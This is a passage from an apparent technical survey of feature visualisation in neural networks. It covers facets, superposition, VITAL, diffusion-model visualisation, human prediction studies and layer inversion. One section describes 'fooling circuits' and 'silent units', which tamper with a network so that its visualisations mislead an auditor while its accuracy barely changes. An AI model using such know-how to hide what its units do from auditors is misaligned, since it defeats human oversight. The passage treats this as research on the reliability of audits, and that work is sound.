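### One picture per kind of stimulus

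Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune call the different kinds of stimulus that excite a unit its *facets*, and a unit with several of them *multifaceted*. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* makes a separate picture for each facet of a class neuron in a close relative of AlexNet:

1. Compute the 4,096-number code of each of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class, at the last layer before the class scores.
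2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar codes close together.
3. Divide the resulting map into ten clusters with the k-means algorithm.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average image, with total variation and random shifts as priors.

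For the "bell pepper" neuron, this produced images of single red peppers, groups of peppers, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. For the "grocery store" neuron, it produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Colours became more natural because each image no longer had to show every facet at once.

The method changes only the starting point, so it works only if the unit's activation has separate peaks. The unit $a = x_1 + x_2$ has one peak among images of norm 1, so every search ends at the same mixed pepper. A unit that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has two peaks, so a search that starts at (0.6, 0.2) ends at (1, 0), and one that starts at (0.2, 0.6) ends at (0, 1).

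Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found signs of separate peaks in the real network. When they started the search from blends of two photographs from different clusters, it usually produced one facet or the other and rarely a hybrid. But different starting images did not always lead to different facets. Starts from stuffed or cut-open peppers led to whole peppers, perhaps because stuffing has little effect on the neuron. In the fully connected hidden layers, starts as different as a photocopier and a truck sometimes led to the same yellow dog.

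The average image may already contain a faint copy of the 15 photographs, which the search only has to sharpen. The evidence is mixed, because the finished pictures keep the colour layout of the starting image but often have different outlines and show objects at a different scale. Their colours, at least, therefore come largely from the photographs. The number of facets shown is also a choice, because ten clusters yield ten pictures whether the unit has two facets or thirty.

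For hidden units, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated each unit most strongly. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets grew more different from one another. The picture for one sixth-layer unit showed a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The unit's top images included both, along with whales and sharks. It may detect "something underwater" or respond to several unrelated things. They tried two further methods and could not tell which.

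### Whether a single neuron has one main job

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to unrelated things. The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. If so, a muddled picture may accurately show a unit that responds to unrelated things, and it makes more sense to visualise other directions in the layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports this view for AlexNet, where explanations based on principal components of the activations were more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also warn that superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons in vision networks.

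In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. The best-known example of superposition was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now considers it ordinary generalisation. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to architectural problems and weak tools. Cammarata reports that changing the architecture, while keeping the same model size and training data, made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret.

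Cammarata also examined language models, mainly the neurons in their MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says these preliminary figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. Much of the apparent muddle in what neurons detect comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

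A neuron that fires on two unrelated inputs can also have a single effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Activation maximisation would miss the "John" neuron's shared output because it searches only for inputs that make a neuron fire.

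Cammarata counts the jobs a neuron has across many inputs, whereas Shone and Dunlap count what it contributes on one occasion, so their 1% doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. Other findings broadly support Cammarata's claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single or dominant mode of operation, though some are "genuinely polysemantic". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

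That last figure may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 to 286,000 in the largest. This makes it harder to explain a single prediction completely, but it doesn't test whether each neuron has one main function.

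The dispute depends partly on which units are meant. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this kind of compression in the residual stream (the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to) but not in the MLP neurons. The AlexNet result doesn't contradict Cammarata much, since Cammarata accepts that older vision networks look messy. For vision units, it is safer to make one picture per cluster and check whether the clusters are related.

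### VITAL: matching real images instead of maximising

In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues search for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximizing activation. This penalizes repetition. If a photograph of a dog strongly excites an eye channel at two positions, a picture that excites it at forty is a bad match.

VITAL uses 50 random training images of a class as the references for that class's neuron. For a hidden unit, it cuts the training images into patches, ranks the patches by the unit's average activation, and keeps the top 50, each from a different image.

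The matching works on one channel at a time. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its values for two reference images are (0, 1, 0, 7) and (5, 0, 1, 0). Sorted from low to high, these are (0, 0, 1, 7) and (0, 0, 1, 5), and their average is (0, 0, 1, 6). If the synthetic picture currently has the values (6, 1, 7, 5), its lowest value, 1, gets the lowest target, 0; 5 also gets 0, 6 gets 1, and 7 gets 6. In the original order, the targets are (1, 0, 6, 0). The loss is the mean squared difference, $(25 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 13$. Gradient descent on this loss keeps the strongest response high and suppresses the other two strong responses.

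Summed over the chosen layers, with $z_l$ for the picture's activations and $z_l^r$ for the rearranged targets, the objective is

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \sum_l \frac{1}{|z_l|}\,\big\| z_l(x) - z_l^r \big\|_2^2 + R(x).$$

Here $|z_l|$ is the number of values and $R$ combines total variation with a norm penalty. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, VITAL matches five blocks of layers. The early blocks provide colour and texture, and the late ones provide shape along with more fine noise.

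Sorting discards positions, so the loss constrains how often a channel responds strongly but not where. Görgün and colleagues say their method loses local detail and handles complex spatial arrangements poorly. Its failures include an ambulance, a vacuum cleaner and a malformed Persian cat.

Matching alone would copy the grass along with the beak. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts at the target unit and passes its activation back through the network, dividing it among earlier neurons according to their contributions. In one example, an ear-detecting unit had two active channels below it, one responding to ears and one to the background, but only the ear channel was relevant. A background activation of 5 with a relevance of 0 enters the loss as 0, so matching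 doesn't try to reproduce the background.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score while matching the mean and variance of each channel. They made three pictures for every ImageNet class, then classified the pictures with the ResNet50 under study and with CLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image fits a caption. The figures are percentages.

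| Pictures | Right class, ResNet50 | Right class, CLIP | In CLIP's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 29.7 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 92.6 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | 92.2 |

The network used to optimise DeepInversion's pictures recognises them much more often than CLIP does. With VITAL, both networks recognise the pictures nearly as often as photographs. CLIP's recognition rate doesn't measure realism, though. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's pictures but only 64.8% of the photographs. The rate is also an imperfect measure of readability. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures easier to read at a higher resolution, but CLIP recognised just 1.6% of those.

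Fifty-eight people also judged the pictures in three tasks. In the first, they saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected it. In the second, they rated how well a picture of a hidden unit matched image crops that strongly excited that unit. In the third, they described a picture in their own words, and a text encoder measured how close the description came to the class name. VITAL did best in all three tasks, and in the third its median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods.

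The third task is the most convincing, because participants had no hint of the answer. The second favours VITAL, because VITAL builds its pictures to match highly activating crops. In another study, 42 people had to predict a unit's responses. VITAL's lead for hidden units was smaller there, with 95.2% correct against 88.9% for MACO.

### Whether matching imports information the unit does not hold

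A picture built to resemble real dogs may show what dogs look like instead of what the unit has learned about them.

For class neurons, Görgün and colleagues' own results largely support this. Their standard class pictures use no relevance weighting. When they added it for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and the colour of its spore print remained. The stem in the standard picture came from the reference photographs, and the class neuron made little use of it. They describe the choice as a trade-off between pictures people understand and pictures faithful to the network's reasoning. The CLIP figure of 66.6% is for pictures of the first kind.

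Without relevance weighting, the loss compares activations in the layers below the class neuron, with references chosen by human label. The neuron's own weights don't enter the loss, so replacing them with random numbers would produce the same picture. Such a picture shows what the network's layers compute for photographs of a class, but not how the class neuron uses that information.

An experiment with contaminated references supports the same conclusion. Görgün and colleagues put 5, 10 and then 20 images from outside the class into the reference set. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while the accuracy of the ResNet50 under study stayed above 99.8%. The content of the pictures thus depended on the references in a way that couldn't be detected from the ResNet50's accuracy. When the references were chosen at random, without regard to class or activation, the pictures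 lost coherence altogether.

The objection is weaker for hidden units, because the unit helps choose the reference patches and determines the relevance scores. On 90 such units in ResNet50, VITAL's pictures excited the unit slightly more, on average, than its 50 most exciting photographs did, and MACO's excited it less. VITAL's use of the references therefore didn't come with weaker activation. But its pictures still depend on accurate relevance scores and can't contain anything missing from the reference patches, so VITAL could miss a response like the one Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel had to flowers.

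Choosing different reference images also allows one picture per facet. Görgün and colleagues divided the training images of three classes into ten clusters each and made a VITAL picture of each cluster from the 50 images nearest its centre. The pictures varied across the class. They did the same with the top patches of four ResNet50 channels whose MACO pictures looked muddled. This separated a burrito from a dog's body in one channel and a mattress from a racing car in another. Some channels therefore respond to more than one kind of object, but four chosen cases can't show how common such channels are.

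### Latent visualisation by optimisation

Activation maximisation needs further changes for a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise over many time-steps. The model expects a noisy input, the right amount of noise depends on the time-step, and a unit may do different things early and late. Many of these models also work on a *latent*, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder turns into pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, deal with these problems in a method they call latent visualisation by optimisation. It has four steps:

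1. Run the model on its training images and count how often the unit is among the 20 most active at each time-step. Choose up to three peaks, at least 100 time-steps apart.
2. Make a starting image by *steering*, which means adding the unit's direction to the layer's activations while the model generates an image.
3. Change the latent by gradient ascent for 100 steps, with random transformations and a filter that weakens high frequencies in the gradient.
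4. Decode the latent into a picture.

In the third step, the method can mix fresh noise $\epsilon$ into the latent $z$ before each forward pass:

$$z_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from the model's noise schedule. At a time-step where it equals 0.25, the model receives half the latent plus 0.87 times the noise, as it did in training. A penalty also discourages latent values above 3 in magnitude, which were rare in the decoder's training and come out as overexposed colours. The added noise improved some pictures and spoiled others, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried each unit with and without it and kept the better picture.

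They applied the method to one attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared its raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder. For raw channel 25, the search raised the activation to 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but the picture was an unreadable jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Pictures of the autoencoder features were much clearer, and included roses, cables and human figures. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's findings, which concern MLP neurons. The two sets of pictures used separately tuned priors, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference.

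Autoencoder feature 9984 is the best argument for the method. The training images that activated it most had no object or texture in common, and steering gave a fairly uniform grey-beige pattern. The optimised pictures consistently showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski looked at the training images again, they saw that all of them shared this diagonal composition. They would probably have missed it if they had only searched through dataset examples.

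Without a steered image as the starting point, every tested unit gave only noise. The final pictures can still contain content that the steered images lack, such as the diagonal that appeared for feature 9984. For the human-figure feature, however, the result at one of the three time-steps was little more than its starting image.

The picture of autoencoder feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd until stronger random transformations turned it into cables, which matched the feature's dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the stronger prior helped the search escape a poor local maximum. That may be right, but when researchers prefer settings whose pictures agree with the dataset examples, the agreement is no longer independent evidence. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also judged all the pictures by eye and tuned the method on the first 30 units of each kind. Most of the features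 they present are numbered around 10,000, so it is unclear how typical those features are.

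## How to test whether a synthesised picture describes the unit

Many of the pictures described so far have passed only the test of making sense to the people who made them. A picture can make sense and still misdescribe the unit. Stricter tests check whether people can use the picture to predict the unit's responses, whether the network processes the picture as it processes photographs, and whether someone could change the picture without changing what the network does with photographs.

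### Predicting a unit's response from its picture

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1. In each trial, participants saw reference images that excite one channel most and least. Alongside them were two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. Participants chose the photograph they thought excited the channel more, then learned the right answer. The reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs. A control condition had no reference images.

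The ten participants in the first experiment scored 82% with synthetic images, 92% with photographs and close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, with no reference images. With photographs they were also more confident and reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. So the synthetic images carry information about the channel, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

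A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same ordering. When people saw just one strongly exciting image, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. In the first experiment, scores were slightly, but not significantly, higher for channels chosen for their clear pictures than for randomly chosen channels. All these scores are close to a best case, because the two photographs in the centre came from opposite extremes of the channel's range.

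Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task, since the reference and query images come from the same dataset. If a channel responds to dog collars, a person who thinks it responds to dogs will still pick the right photograph most of the time. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation avoids this confusion by separating what causes a response from what accompanies it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a task in which this distinction should matter.

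One test used two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a channel, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. In one copy the square sat where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to collars, for example, should choose the copy in which the collar is still visible.

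Online participants got 67% right with synthetic images. They got 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of both kinds, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. With no reference images they still got 60%, and a simple rule of choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gets 63%. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants. Synthetic images therefore helped about as much as photographs, which had done better in the earlier test. The square that covers part of the image has a fixed size and shape, so it can't always cover just the part that matters, and a finer intervention might separate the methods. In the same study, the researchers repeated the original two-choice task online with some of the original channels, and photographs again did better.

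*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the two-choice task to 767 units in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants shown photographs chose correctly around 80% of the time, and photographs helped more than synthetic images in every model where the two were compared. Larger and more accurate models were no easier to understand. Synthetic images helped participants more with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that mislead a classifier) than with an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped more than synthetic images.

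For two of the models, the researchers replaced the query photographs that most excited the unit with slightly less extreme ones, near the 99th percentile of its activations, and accuracy with synthetic images dropped almost to chance. These photographs might excite the unit for a different reason from the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that each unit's activations taper off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This only partly answers the objection, because a unit that responds to both red and green peppers could also have a smooth range of activations.

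Testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, according to an estimate in the 2023 study. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers computed scores for how clear, similar or mixed a unit's example images appear to people. In user studies that checked these scores against human judgement, the scores often did better than the participants. However, the scores measure how readable the examples are, and readable examples can still lead people to the wrong prediction.

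A pilot study by Zhou and colleagues has the same limitation. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four pictures for each of 100 sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the pictures in a set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. Zhou and colleagues' own method scored higher than two others, MACO and DiffExplainer. But clear pictures of dogs would earn a high rating even if the feature responded to collars. Görgün and colleagues' option-based study for VITAL is closer to the original prediction task.

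### Comparing how the network processes pictures and photographs

A synthesised picture may excite a unit through different earlier units than photographs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* warns that a strong response to its synthetic face doesn't mean the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues developed a check that needs no human participants (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024). If a picture for the "cat" neuron explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats. They chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each class's neuron in InceptionV1, and compared the codes of the pictures and photographs at every layer.

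They compare codes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the entries of two codes rank in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Suppose a layer has four units, and two cat photographs produce the codes (5, 1, 3, 0) and (9, 2, 4, 1). The entries rank in the same order, so the correlation is 1. A synthetic picture with the code (0, 8, 1, 6) has a correlation of −0.8 with each photograph. Because only the order counts, a picture's correlation with a photograph does not fall merely because the picture excites every unit more strongly.

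Even two photographs of cats agree more in some layers than in others, so Geirhos and colleagues rescale the result for each layer $l$:

$$\tilde{s}_l = \frac{s_l^{\text{picture}} - s_l^{\text{different}}}{s_l^{\text{same}} - s_l^{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $s_l^{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_l^{\text{different}}$ between photographs of different classes, and $s_l^{\text{picture}}$ between photographs of a class and synthetic pictures for it. A value of 1 means the picture is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is. A value of 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph of another class, such as an aeroplane. With correlations of 0.12 for the picture, 0.10 for different classes and 0.30 for the same class, the value is 0.1.

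The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. A mismatch in the earliest layers isn't very damaging, since a picture could have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. A mismatch in the middle layers matters more, because Olah and colleagues described those layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat.

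Geirhos and colleagues tested a reviewer's suggestion that the pictures fail simply because they differ from the training data. They recomputed the two baselines with photographs from other datasets, including NINCO, whose objects belong to none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets were still far more alike than pictures and ImageNet photographs were, so an ordinary change of dataset can't explain the failure. But the pictures are probably much further from the training data than NINCO is, given how they look.

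The comparison covers whole layers, including positions, so a picture tiled with cat faces might score lower than one with a single face in the middle, even if both activated the same filters. Averaging each channel over its positions would show how much of the gap comes from layout. A high score is also weak evidence that the picture describes the unit. If a unit responds to grass and its picture shows realistic cows on grass, the network will process the picture much like a photograph of cows, and the picture will score high.

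*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a later method and applies the check to it. The search starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximises

$$a\big(\tau(x)\big) - \lambda\,\big\| f^l(\tau(x)) - f^l(\tau(x_0)) \big\|,$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation, $\tau$ is a random transformation applied to both images, and $l$ is usually an early layer. The second term keeps the code of the picture close to that of the photograph. Conventional pictures again did badly. The accentuated ones correlated better with photographs of their class, on average, than those photographs did with one another.

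Some of this success is built into the method, because the search starts from a photograph and the objective penalises moving away from that photograph's code. When $\lambda$ was 0, the network processed the pictures less like natural images and more like conventional pictures. Similar caution would apply if VITAL passed the test, because it also matches activations in earlier layers to those of photographs.

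The accentuated pictures could also mislead, even though they passed the test. When the search altered a photograph of an iguana to raise its "school bus" score, bus-like features appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. The method therefore adds a mask meant to show changes only where the unit was already responding.

*Feature Accentuation* also reports a small prediction test. Participants saw an explanation of why one photograph excited a unit, then chose which of two similar photographs excited it strongly. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated pictures, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation ($p = 0.021$), but this is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about 5 points for each score.

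Recent evidence suggests that image encoders, networks that turn an image into a single vector, can reach similar vectors by separate routes. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes optimised images that consist of sparse marks on a white canvas, yet receive vectors very similar to that of a chosen target. Gradually blending from a plain white canvas to such an image generally raised the similarity to the target. Blending from the marked canvas to a real photograph of the target often made the similarity fall sharply before it recovered. This dip would be surprising if the marks were a faint version of what the photograph contains. However, the dip is only suggestive, because a half-and-half blend is itself an odd image.

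### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether someone with access to a network could choose what its pictures show. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. They did this with two different modifications.

The *fooling circuit* uses a small added classifier to detect whether the input is a photograph or an image from a synthesis run. The circuit passes on the original unit's activation for photographs and a decoy's activation for synthetic images, so the search ends up with a picture of whatever excites the decoy. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart, because the search starts from noise and its images don't look like photographs at any stage. The classifier was right on 99.49% of new images.

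Geirhos and colleagues put fooling circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1, which let them swap the class neurons' pictures or make a neuron's picture show the *Mona Lisa*. Replacing the pictures for the whole layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.15% to 68.74%, because the classifier occasionally made mistakes.

Their other method adds *silent units*, which output zero for every training image and so don't affect the network's normal computation. They become active only when an input activates the layer more strongly than photographs do, as inputs made by activation maximisation usually do. The silent units then dominate the search. In one layer of ResNet-50, activation maximisation produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units, and accuracy didn't change. In a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks, natural and synthetic inputs produced more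 similar activations, so the method separated them less cleanly, and accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

Neither method shows that pictures from an untampered network are wrong. The fooling circuit leaves the original unit and the decoy in place with their own pictures, so someone who inspected the whole network might notice the tampering. But a regulator auditing a company's network can't rely on synthetic pictures alone to find out what the units do. A search that stopped at activations within the natural range might avoid the silent units, though Geirhos and colleagues expect that a new manipulation could get around this defence. Photographs don't guarantee a correct answer either. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and colleagues that changed which photographs excite a unit most while leaving its synthetic picture alone.

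### Why a maximum does not determine the other values

Both manipulations are possible because knowing where a function peaks does not determine its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues proved a precise version of this. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for an image $x$, with pixel values and activations both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the search works perfectly and finds the least and most exciting images, along with the activations they produce:

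$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

Let $D$ be any rule for predicting the whole function from these four items, whether a formula or a person's judgement. Then for every $f$ there is another function $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ for which

$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \big| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Always guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ gives an error of at most half the range, and the two images can't guarantee a smaller one. A second theorem shows that they can't guarantee a correct answer even on the easier task of predicting whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both theorems hold even if the functions are known to be neural networks, or known to be monotonic.

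A pair of functions of one variable illustrates the problem:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. But at $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. If $x$ measures how closely an image resembles a perfect red pepper, $f_1$ stays at 0 up to halfway, while $f_2$ responds fully from halfway on. The synthetic picture for both is the same perfect pepper. Tilting the flat parts slightly would give each function a single highest and lowest point and barely change the gap between the functions at $x = 0.5$.

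Stronger assumptions about the function reduce the unavoidable error less than one might expect. If the function is convex, meaning that its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them, the error falls only from half the range to a quarter. Knowing a limit on how steeply the function can change may help if the limit is low enough. Constant functions and linear functions of one variable can always be predicted exactly from $\Phi(f)$.

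Even two different linear units can have the same lowest and highest points. If two pixels are each limited to values between 0 and 1, the units $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and $4x_1 + 3x_2$ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 7 at (1, 1). If the search instead uses the norm penalty from the earlier example, without limits on the pixels, it ends at (3, 4) for the first unit and (4, 3) for the second, which distinguishes them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty can help in this way. Their theorems concern plain maximisation, so a suitable prior can add information if one already knows enough about the form of the unit.

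These worst-case results guarantee that every non-constant unit has a misleading counterpart among the possible functions, but they don't show that training on photographs would ever produce it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their examples are simple functions, which ordinary training could plausibly learn. How often it does is an open problem, and solving it would require a much better understanding of what training produces. The first theorem also counts an error on any image, including noise that nobody would ask the network to classify.

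The 82% score that Borowski and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with the theorems. People have expectations about which photographs resemble a picture in the relevant way, and for most of the tested channels those expectations were good enough to tell the two extremes apart. The near-chance scores with less extreme photographs look more like the problem in the example, where two units agree at their peaks and differ in between. The theorems also give no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic pictures. Two units can share the ten photographs that excite them most and still respond differently to the rest, so the evidence that photographs work better comes from the experiments.

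### Safer ways to use the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues still regard synthetic pictures as useful for exploration. A researcher can use a picture to guess what a unit responds to, then test the guess by other means. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found their diffusion model's diagonal feature this way.

They also recommend always showing dataset examples next to synthetic pictures. The occlusion experiment gives little reason to expect this to improve predictions, because a mixture of both kinds scored no higher than either kind alone. A stronger reason to show both is that each kind can reveal something the other misses, as the synthetic images did for Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel.

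They recommend running the similarity check on new visualisation methods. More ambitiously, they propose building networks whose units have a simpler form, so that a unit's maximum reveals more about the rest of its function. They tested part of the reasoning behind this proposal on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which the 2023 study had measured human accuracy. Starting from photographs that excited each unit strongly, they ran activation maximisation and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. The gradient of a linear unit wouldn't change at all.

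Geirhos and colleagues found that units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps of the search were easier for people to predict. The rank correlation between the angle of this change and the human score was −0.36, and it weakened when they included later steps. A second measure, how far the search deviated from a straight line between its first and last images, had almost no correlation with the human score (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary and suggest training networks to have more linear units, then testing whether people can predict those units better.

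## How to reconstruct an image from its code at one layer

To invert a layer, one records a photograph's code at that layer and searches for an image with the same code. Mahendran and Vedaldi do this by gradient descent on the pixels. The search has a known target, unlike the one in activation maximisation, so one can measure how close the result comes. At deep layers, a close match is harder to interpret than to measure, because many images share the same code and some look nothing like the photograph.

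### The objective and the search

Let $h_0 = f^l(x_0)$ be the code of the photograph $x_0$ at layer $l$. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise

$$E(x) = \frac{\|f^l(\sigma x) - h_0\|^2}{\|h_0\|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \sum_i |x_i|^6 + \lambda_{TV} R_{TV}(x).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two codes. Dividing by $\|h_0\|^2$ puts it on a similar scale for every layer, with a value of 1 for a code of zeros and 0 for a perfect match. The constant $\sigma$ is the average norm of natural images. It lets the search work with an image of norm about 1 while the network receives pixel values in the range it was built for.

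The other two terms are the image prior. The sum of sixth powers limits the range of pixel values. Doubling a pixel value multiplies its penalty by 64, so the term has little effect on moderate values and a large effect on extreme ones. $R_{TV}$ is the total variation penalty from the opening section.

The raw penalties can differ from the code distance by many orders of magnitude, so Mahendran and Vedaldi choose starting values for the weights $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\lambda_{TV}$ that bring every term to roughly 1. If all the pixels of an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns lie at the edge of the natural range, $B = 128$, the sum of sixth powers is about $HW(B/\sigma)^6$, so they set $\lambda_\alpha$ to about $\sigma^6/(HWB^6)$. They set $\lambda_{TV}$ in the same way, assuming that neighbouring pixels typically differ by a small fraction of $B$, such as 1%.

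The search starts from random noise, so everything it learns about the photograph comes from the code. It uses gradient descent with *momentum*, which keeps a running total $v$ of recent gradients:

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v - \eta\,\nabla E(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v.$$

If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to ten times the size of a plain gradient step. If it keeps reversing, successive gradients partly cancel. After a few hundred steps, Mahendran and Vedaldi reduce $\eta$ to a tenth of its value and continue until the search converges.

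In the extended version of their paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi adapt the step size for each pixel and shift the image at random before each forward pass. They run 300 steps with the shifts and 50 without. On an ordinary processor, a reconstruction takes a few seconds for early layers and a few minutes for deep ones.

### A layer that adds two pixels

Suppose a layer maps a two-pixel image $(x_1, x_2)$ to the code $x_1 + x_2$. The images (3, 1), (2, 2), (0, 4), (104, −100) and every other point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 4$ all have the code 4. The code determines the sum of the pixels but not their difference.

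With the squared norm as a simple prior, the objective is

$$\frac{(x_1 + x_2 - 4)^2}{16} + \lambda\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

By symmetry, both pixels equal $2/(1 + 8\lambda)$ at the minimum. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the search returns (1.85, 1.85), whose code is 3.70, so the prior pulls the result slightly off the line. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the result approaches (2, 2), the point on the line with the smallest norm. That point has zero code error but still differs from (3, 1) by 1 in each pixel, a distance of 1.41. A better search could not remove this error, because the layer discarded the information needed to correct it.

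If $\lambda$ is zero, the result depends on the starting point. Each gradient step changes both pixels by the same amount, so a search from (5, 1) ends at (4, 0) and a search from (1, 5) ends at (0, 4).

### Why the total variation exponent is above 1

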